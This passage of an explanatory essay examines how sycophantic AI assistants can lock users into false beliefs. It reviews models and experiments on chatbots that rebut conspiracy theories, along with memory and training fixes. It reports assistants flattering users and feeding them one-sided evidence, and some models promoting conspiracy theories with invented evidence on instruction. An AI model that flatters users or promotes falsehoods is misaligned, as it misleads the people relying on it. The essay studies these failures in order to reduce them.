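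Unlike the urn, the vaccine user faces an outward push. Once she is nearly certain, each reply that follows her view adds about the same amount to her log-odds, so the opposition has to be stronger than that push. Friedman's urn ends path dependence the same way an assistant that always contradicts its user does, by bringing everyone to the middle regardless of the facts.

### Knowing which replies to trust

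The parents who copied one another's vaccination decisions also needed very little outside evidence to change course, because the belief behind a cascade stays weak no matter how many people join it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) calls this "precarious stability".

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, prove that the share of people in such a queue who have to ignore everyone else and follow only their own evidence can shrink towards zero as the queue grows, and later people will still almost always choose correctly. With evidence as weak as in the vaccine example, the best share under their formula is about one in ten around the thousandth parent and one in 10,000 around the millionth. The chance that the *t*-th parent chooses wrongly then falls roughly as 40/*t*, instead of staying at 37%. They also mention Daniel Sgroi's proposal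 to use the first few people as "guinea pigs" who must follow their own evidence, which resembles starting a conversation with impartial replies.

A few independent choices are enough because everyone in the queue knows how common they are, so a parent who sees an unusual choice can work out how likely it is to reveal real evidence. The naive vaccine user, by contrast, needs a majority of impartial replies because she gives the other replies just as much weight.

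Suppose she instead knew that one reply in ten was impartial and the rest followed her view. After she says "dangerous", a favourable item has a 42% chance of appearing if vaccines are safe and a 40% chance if they are not, so it should multiply her odds that they are safe by only 1.05, rather than 1.5. She would always reach the truth eventually, but becoming 99% sure would take more than 5,000 replies on average. If the assistant also marked which replies were impartial, she could ignore the others and become 99% sure after about 600. In theory, labelling a few impartial replies could help her as much as making most replies impartial, provided she believed the labels and acted on them.

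### Making people try what they avoid

Impartial replies can't help someone who has stopped using the assistant. Forced exploration would give new evidence to the user who abandoned a good medical assistant after one useless answer. Suppose a website sends one in ten of her questions to the assistant anyway. She is 39% confident that it is good. Once the forced questions have produced one more useful answer than useless ones, her confidence would return to 60%, and she would choose the assistant herself. That takes two and a half forced questions on average, or about 25 questions in all. If the assistant is poor, she gets two fewer useful answers per hundred questions, on average, for as long as the policy continues.

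People explore a little on their own, but this may not be enough. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* models people who each make a short series of choices and can see the results of everyone before them. One motivating case is people who prompt an AI several times, keep the best result and share what they learned. Each person has a reason to experiment early in their series. But if every try takes some effort, everyone may still abandon the better option after a limited number of tries, however long each person's series is. The paper concludes that some exploration has to come from outside.

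Exploration also has to involve informative questions. Harrison and colleagues' seller learned nothing by charging a price of 1, because both theories of demand predicted the same sales. At a price of 1.1, one theory predicts a sale 41% of the time and the other 47%, so every customer provides some information. Harrison and colleagues prove that if a seller always keeps the two predictions at least a fixed distance apart, the seller's belief approaches the truth exponentially fast. They also give two modified versions of the short-sighted policy whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. The person who asks whether anyone has fallen ill after a flu shot could instead ask whether vaccinated people fall ill more often than unvaccinated people.

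Forced exploration would not help the user whose assistant follows her view. If she had to say "safe" and "dangerous" equally often, the assistant would give her favourable items half the time whether or not vaccines were safe. Her evidence would be random, so her belief would drift between certainty that vaccines are safe and certainty that they are dangerous, without settling on either.

### Counting each observation once

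A different error is to count the same evidence again when it comes back in a new form, such as an assistant's summary of what the user told it. A report that only relays earlier evidence should not change the log-odds, and a new observation should change them by the same amount no matter how many such reports came before it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to follow this rule. They used invented cases with questions such as whether a valve was open. Each report stated whether it was a new measurement or a copy, and linked to any report it relied on. Versions given ordinary training on the same cases shifted their log-odds by 1.0 and 1.1 after eight relays, enough to move a belief from 50% to about 75% with no new evidence. With the new training, the shift was about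 0.1. The models' errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% and 44%.

A model could pass the relay test by ignoring everything, so Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, where one was a copy and the other a new measurement. The ordinary versions barely distinguished them, showing only 3% and 7% of the difference they should have. The specially trained versions showed 78% and 77%.

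They then simulated a feedback loop in which people repeated the AI's reports more often when it sounded confident. The new training reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. No real people took part, and the models were always given correct information about where each report came from. An assistant reading a long chat or a saved note would often have to infer the source.

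In Qiu and colleagues' model of users and an assistant who learn from one another, this rule would remove the cause of lock-in, because repeats of old measurements would no longer count as new ones. It would help the vaccine user much less, because her own message determined which items she saw, even though each may be a separate observation from a good source. To correct for that, she would have to know how the assistant chose each item as well as where it came from.

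### Starting again

Whether a fresh conversation helps depends on the assistant. If the assistant follows the user's view throughout, a user who starts a new conversation at 50% confidence has another even chance of ending up wrong. Taking the majority answer from five such conversations leaves that chance at 50%.

Restarting helps when each conversation has some connection to the facts. If a quarter of replies are impartial, a single conversation leads to lasting false certainty 29% of the time, but at least three out of five conversations do so only 15% of the time. Like the restart test for sycophancy, this works only if the user returns to 50% confidence before each conversation and the assistant keeps no notes from earlier ones.

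### When to intervene

Timing matters most in the two-valley model of Ghosh and colleagues. Suppose the feedback is twice as strong as the threshold, so that a user would settle at 90% confidence in a delusion. If outside evidence reaches her at 52.5%, it only has to push her back over the ridge at 50%. Once she has settled in the valley, the evidence has to be about nine times as strong to get her out.

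Weaker evidence barely moves her, even if it continues indefinitely. Steady evidence half as strong as she needs lowers her confidence from 90% to 88% and no further, unless random fluctuations push her past the tipping point. Stronger evidence has to last only until she passes that point, because the feedback then keeps moving her in the same direction. In the vaccine model, by contrast, impartial evidence above the threshold eventually succeeds no matter how late it starts.

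Reducing the feedback also makes escape easier. The push needed to escape is about eleven times smaller when the feedback is 20% above the threshold than when it is twice the threshold. A person might therefore try a less agreeable assistant before looking at the counter-evidence.

In Ghosh and colleagues' network model, the advantage of a few fast teachers over many slow ones also requires that the teachers start out more deluded than the point at which the others tip back towards reality. If they start closer to the truth than that, the same formula implies that spreading the effort over more teachers is quicker.

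## Which interventions have worked when tested?

In the models, an assistant that ignores the user's view when choosing evidence corrects her more reliably than one that contradicts her. Most experiments, though, have tested assistants that contradict the user. People typically spend a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue against one of their beliefs, then rate that belief again.

### Conspiracy theories

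The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). The researchers had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more (1.15 standard deviations) than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points.

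The effect in the first experiment lasted, with no significant change in average belief ten days or two months later. Even if the 14% of people who skipped the follow-up had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a similar result by Corbett and Tangen for misconceptions about psychology. A personalised conversation with an AI corrected more misconceptions at first than a textbook refutation did, and both groups still did better than a control group two months later.

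This persistence is some evidence against a strong pull back towards the old belief. In Ghosh and colleagues' two-valley model, a person pushed only part of the way out of a delusion slides back in. Nearly three quarters of the people who argued with the AI still rated their theory at 50 or above afterwards, yet the group's average then stayed the same. Some of them could still have slid back, if the ratings of people who had dropped below 50 kept falling and balanced the average.

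Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one part of the conversation at a time to find out which part mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
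| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so the warning, for example, may have weakened the effect a little. In a second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. These results are encouraging for impartial replies, since an AI that merely informed people did as well as one that set out to persuade them. However, the informing AI still gave people counterarguments, so it was not strictly impartial.

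Near-certainty that people reach with a chatbot may be easier to undo than the models suggest, if they hold those beliefs no more firmly than participants in the second experiment held theirs. Average belief in that experiment fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Read as probabilities, that is a loss of 0.76 in log-odds, slightly less than two unfavourable items take away in the vaccine model. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence would move someone at 99% only to 98%. But the most convinced fifth of participants lowered their ratings too, and the effect in points did not depend significantly on how convinced people had been. Either the AI had much stronger evidence for the most convinced people, which seems unlikely, or someone who puts a slider at 99 holds the belief less firmly than a Bayesian at 99% would.

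The models also imply that evidence helps most when it comes early. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*) tested the method within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control groups, roughly half the effect on older theories. In both cases, a list of 15 checked facts reduced belief less than the conversation did. The AI had much less information to use than it did for older theories, so the smaller effect doesn't show that early correction is weaker. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the AI relied more than usual on urging caution.

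The follow-up surveys, one to two months later, asked about other events and theories, so we don't know whether belief in the original theories stayed lower. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had argued with the AI had about half the control group's odds of believing the truth would stay hidden. But they were no less inclined than the control group to suspect a conspiracy after a shooting at a church in Michigan.

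### Political opinions

Political opinions often have no right answer, so researchers usually measure how far they are from the middle of a scale. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel asked people about four issues, including gun regulation and the war in Ukraine, and had GPT-4o-mini argue against each person's most extreme opinion. Across two experiments with 1,035 Americans, these opinions became less extreme by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with those of people who chatted about firefighters. A blunt chatbot moderated opinions as much as one that acknowledged people's views and asked questions, but the attentive one also left people warmer towards those who disagreed with them. Hruschka and Appel measured these effects immediately after one conversation.

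In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), GPT-4o tried to persuade people that the United States should keep its support for Ukraine at the current level, which was the middle of the scale. Among 811 participants, polarization was about 20 percentage points lower than in the control group, and the difference was still significant a month later. But the control chatbot was instructed to validate people's opinions and strengthen their confidence, so part of the difference may come from control participants becoming more extreme.

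Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared the AI with human persuaders, who earned a dollar if they succeeded, and with a page of text listing the same arguments. Polarization fell by about 10 points in each group, with no significant difference between them. The experiment had no untreated group, so some of that fall might have happened anyway when people answered the question a second time. Still, the AI had no measurable advantage over plain text, which fits the finding that one tailored message has most of the effect of a conversation.

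Disagreement alone may not change people's positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Talking with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of the other party but agreed with them made people feel warmer towards that party and think its members' views were closer to their own. No version of the chatbot significantly changed people's own positions, and nearly all the other effects had disappeared after a month. People's positions may have stayed the same because these chatbots had to voice a partisan's opinion, whereas those in the conspiracy experiments had to rebut a person's reasons with evidence.

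An experiment on debating supports this explanation. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, by Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), tested 527 people in two sessions two weeks apart, with a different topic each time. Most of them argued with an AI that took the opposite side, while a small group wrote essays alone. Some had to defend their own view and others had to argue against it. People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than those who argued against it, by 0.2 standard deviations, although classroom studies suggest that arguing against your own view makes you more open-minded. The AI gave people defending their own view arguments they disagreed with, whereas people arguing against their own view had to invent those arguments themselves while the AI told them things they already believed. For people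 defending their own view, it made no significant difference whether the exchange was a debate or a friendly discussion.

### When in a conversation do people change their minds?

Most of these studies measured belief only before and after the conversation. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built PersuasionTrace, a system that also measures belief after every message from the AI. GPT-5 argued against the participant's position on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", usually for four turns.

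The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their positions changed during the conversation. The 44 people in one group ended only about 4 points closer to the AI's position on a 100-point scale. The 40 in the other group ended about 44 points closer. They shifted sharply early in the conversation, then moved part of the way back and settled. The sorting method produces as many groups as researchers ask for, so the differences between people may be more gradual than two groups suggest.

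In the vaccine model, four items on the same side would keep pushing belief in the same direction, never back, although by less each time near the extremes. Perhaps GPT-5's first replies moved people most because it used its best arguments first, or because people thought of objections once the surprise had worn off. If this also happens in ordinary conversations, the first replies could matter much more than they do in the fair process. But GPT-5 never changed sides in this experiment, whereas a sycophantic assistant's later replies would have followed the person's new opinion.

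### Correction, or a push the other way?

A chatbot that argues against false beliefs needs accurate information about which beliefs are false. In 34 of the conversations about Charlie Kirk, the AI wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Excluding these conversations barely changes the experiment's immediate results, but a tool that corrected millions of people would repeat such errors many times.

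The same methods can also spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Belief averaged 55 at the start, and after one conversation the two groups were about 26 points apart. The standard version had similar effects.

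A second conversation that corrected the false claims quickly narrowed this gap. Belief in the first group fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started and only about 6 points above belief among the people who had heard the case against the theory. However, the correction came within minutes, and the researchers also told people that the AI had misled them. Someone who has spent weeks building on a false belief has more to give up, and an assistant in ordinary use won't tell them that it has been misleading them.

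Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and left it almost as effective at debunking them. Sometimes it began arguing for a theory with true facts and ended up arguing against it. But accuracy is only partial protection. Even in the most accurate quarter of the standard version's conversations, arguing for a theory raised belief by 11.5 points. The selective chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model misleads people in the same way, by presenting true but one-sided facts.

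Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when they were told to promote it and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction, which lowered belief by 14 points.

Walter's chatbot has a different problem, because it was designed to move people toward the middle of the scale rather than toward the truth. That may be reasonable for opinions on how much aid to send Ukraine, but it would make well-informed people's views on vaccine safety less accurate.

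None of these experiments tested lock-in directly, because none recruited people whose beliefs had grown out of conversations with an assistant, or sent them back to that assistant afterwards to see whether the belief returned. Most lasted one session. The researchers also chose the chatbot, whereas outside an experiment, a person who is certain of something would have to choose to argue about it. Even some paid participants quit. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking conversation and three left the unrelated one, although only about twice as many had been assigned to the debunking conversation.

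### Would people use an assistant that disagrees?

Over half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment picked the sycophantic chatbot. People who talked with GPT-4o about conspiracy theories rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. But those who chose the sycophantic chatbot in the choice experiment mostly said it understood them and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was objective.

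*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that truthfulness is among the qualities people most often say they want from AI, though what they say may differ from what they prefer in use. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found extra sycophancy slightly less useful, so there is some limit to how much agreement people want. Hruschka and Appel's attentive chatbot reduced extremity as much as the blunt one did, and people were more willing to talk with it again, so they may be content with an assistant that listens well even if it doesn't take their side.

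### Changing what the assistant remembers

Developers could instead reduce the feedback itself, starting with saved notes, which wouldn't require anyone to sit through an argument. Bensal and colleagues tested three repairs to Mem0 on the moral questions in their benchmark.

| What the model read before the question | Switched to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 5.7% |
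| Mem0's notes | 41.0% |
| Mem0's notes, with a warning that they may contain misconceptions | 26.5% |
| Notes that also drew on the assistant's replies | 20.3% |
| A summary of the conversation | 12.8% |

The summary worked best. The model also answered slightly more questions about long conversations correctly with summaries than with Mem0's notes, while the warning slightly lowered the model's score on those questions. Only the summary made the model give way less than one time in six. Above that rate, a saved opinion could lock in a naive user's belief, assuming the model gave way equally often on every question.

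The fixes are rough. The researchers relabelled the assistant's replies as the user's so that Mem0 would record them, and as a result the notes often recorded both the misconception and its correction as the user's. The summaries can't reconcile new information with old, and will probably get worse as they pile up. Bensal and colleagues see the fixes as proof that memory need not cause this much sycophancy, and don't recommend them as a finished product.

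The first row of the table also comes closest to testing whether starting a new conversation helps. With no earlier messages to read, the model gave the user's wrong answer only 1% of the time, probably by chance. No trial appears to have asked people to start new conversations and then measured what they believed. Even in a new conversation, people may state the same belief again in their first message.

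### Neutral questions and direct instructions

A user can avoid swaying the assistant by leaving her opinion out of the question. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* tested 14 models with 42,000 factual questions, sometimes alone and sometimes with a correct or incorrect opinion attached. The opinions swayed every model, large or small. The most influential wording presented the opinion as shared by the user and the model ("we think"), and the least influential attributed it to another AI. Asking only the question is therefore sensible advice and easy to follow. It works less well late in a conversation, when the assistant has already seen the user's opinion, and a neutral tone won't help if the question can only be answered with evidence for one side.

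Telling the model not to be sycophantic is less reliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in disputes where one of the parties was the user. The small model Qwen2.5-7B kept siding with the user whatever its instructions. GPT-4.1 became somewhat less biased when told to ignore which party was the user, but when told simply not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and began to favour the other party. The paper argues for hiding from the model which party is the user, so that it doesn't have to ignore that information.

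### Training against sycophancy

Developers can train models to be less sycophantic. An early demonstration was *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), which found that Google's PaLM models became more sycophantic with size and with training to follow instructions. Further training on artificial examples made them less likely to repeat a user's opinion, or to endorse sums they could otherwise identify as wrong. This worked best when the researchers left out examples with claims the model couldn't already identify as true or false, presumably because a model can't learn to put facts before a user's opinion if it can't tell what the facts are.

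For recent models, the best evidence comes from comparing successive releases. In Mao and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-6-Sol had a much lower failure rate than GPT-5.5. Training is the likely cause, but comparing two products can't show which change in training was responsible. GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories, which shows that a widely used model can do so, though three of its competitors did not refuse.

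Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tried to make models keep correct answers under pressure. They asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, trivia questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. Afterward, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 20 percentage points larger. Averaged over three sets of questions, almost a quarter of its increases in confidence came when it had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

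The researchers trained a small add-on to estimate, separately for each turn, how likely the model's answer was to be correct, based on the model's internal state. On trivia questions, this reduced the second-turn mismatch from 26% to 2%. They then used the estimates to choose the model's words, combining its preferences from the first turn with those from the current one, and report that the model answered more accurately under pressure. Giving the first turn lasting weight protects a model that started out right, but could make one that started out wrong harder to correct. The tests covered only small, older models.

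All of these tests measured what the assistant said. Nobody has yet shown that a repaired memory system or a less sycophantic model leaves its users with more accurate beliefs after months of use. They probably help at least a little, since in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the less sycophantic of two chatbots brought people's choices closer together. But in the theoretical models, reducing sycophancy from 50% to 30% leaves a naive user above the threshold of one in six (about 17%). We can't tell from a percentage improvement on a benchmark which side of that threshold people are on.

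### Randomizing the first replies

No published trial appears to have randomized an assistant's first replies and then followed people's beliefs. The nearest experiment is in *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), which used a news website where readers voted comments up or down. The researchers randomly gave each of about 101,000 comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote when it was posted.

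One false up-vote on a comment made the next reader 32% more likely to vote it up and raised final scores by 25% on average. A false down-vote had no lasting effect because readers added enough up-votes to correct it. However, a vote on a comment isn't a belief about the world, and each reader saw the score only in passing, whereas a user and an assistant respond to each other repeatedly.

The false votes were used to measure the effect of early accidents and did not remove it. Random first replies from an assistant would also be useful mainly for measuring this effect, since they don't reduce the number of errors in the vaccine model.

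A trial could work like this:

1. Recruit people who are about 50% confident in a harmless claim that has a known answer but that few of them have thought about.
2. Start each person's first conversation with three true items that support the claim, three true items against it, or three that a program picks without seeing what the person wrote.
3. Give half of each group an ordinary assistant with its memory switched on. Give the other half an assistant that picks its evidence without regard to their view.
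4. Have everyone return to the same claim for a dozen sessions over three months, and ask for their probability before and after each one.

If the opening items leave one group at 60% on average and another at 40%, the models predict different gaps between the groups after many more replies.

| How the assistant picks its later replies | Final gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Impartially | 0 points |
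| To be typical of whatever view the user states | 20 points |
| To validate whatever view the user states | 48 points |

Measuring only the gap between the group averages would miss much of the polarization. In the second row, that gap stays at 20 points while nearly everyone in both groups becomes certain of one answer or the other. The researchers would therefore also have to measure how much final beliefs vary among people with the ordinary assistant and compare that with the variation among people with the impartial one. If early chance events affect beliefs and the ordinary assistant preserves those effects, its users' final beliefs should vary more, even when their first replies were the same.

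If final beliefs had a standard deviation of 30 points, the trial would need about 565 people per group to detect a gap of 5 points, before allowing for dropouts. That is feasible, since Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial had 1,364 participants. Participants should be free to skip sessions, because a wrong belief can survive when a person stops asking about it.

At the end, the researchers would give all participants the same strong evidence for the correct answer, which they would owe them anyway. If people who had become certain of the wrong answer changed their minds as readily as the conspiracy believers did, their beliefs would have been path-dependent but not locked in. A second survey two months later, after participants had gone back to their usual assistants, would show whether the correction lasted.
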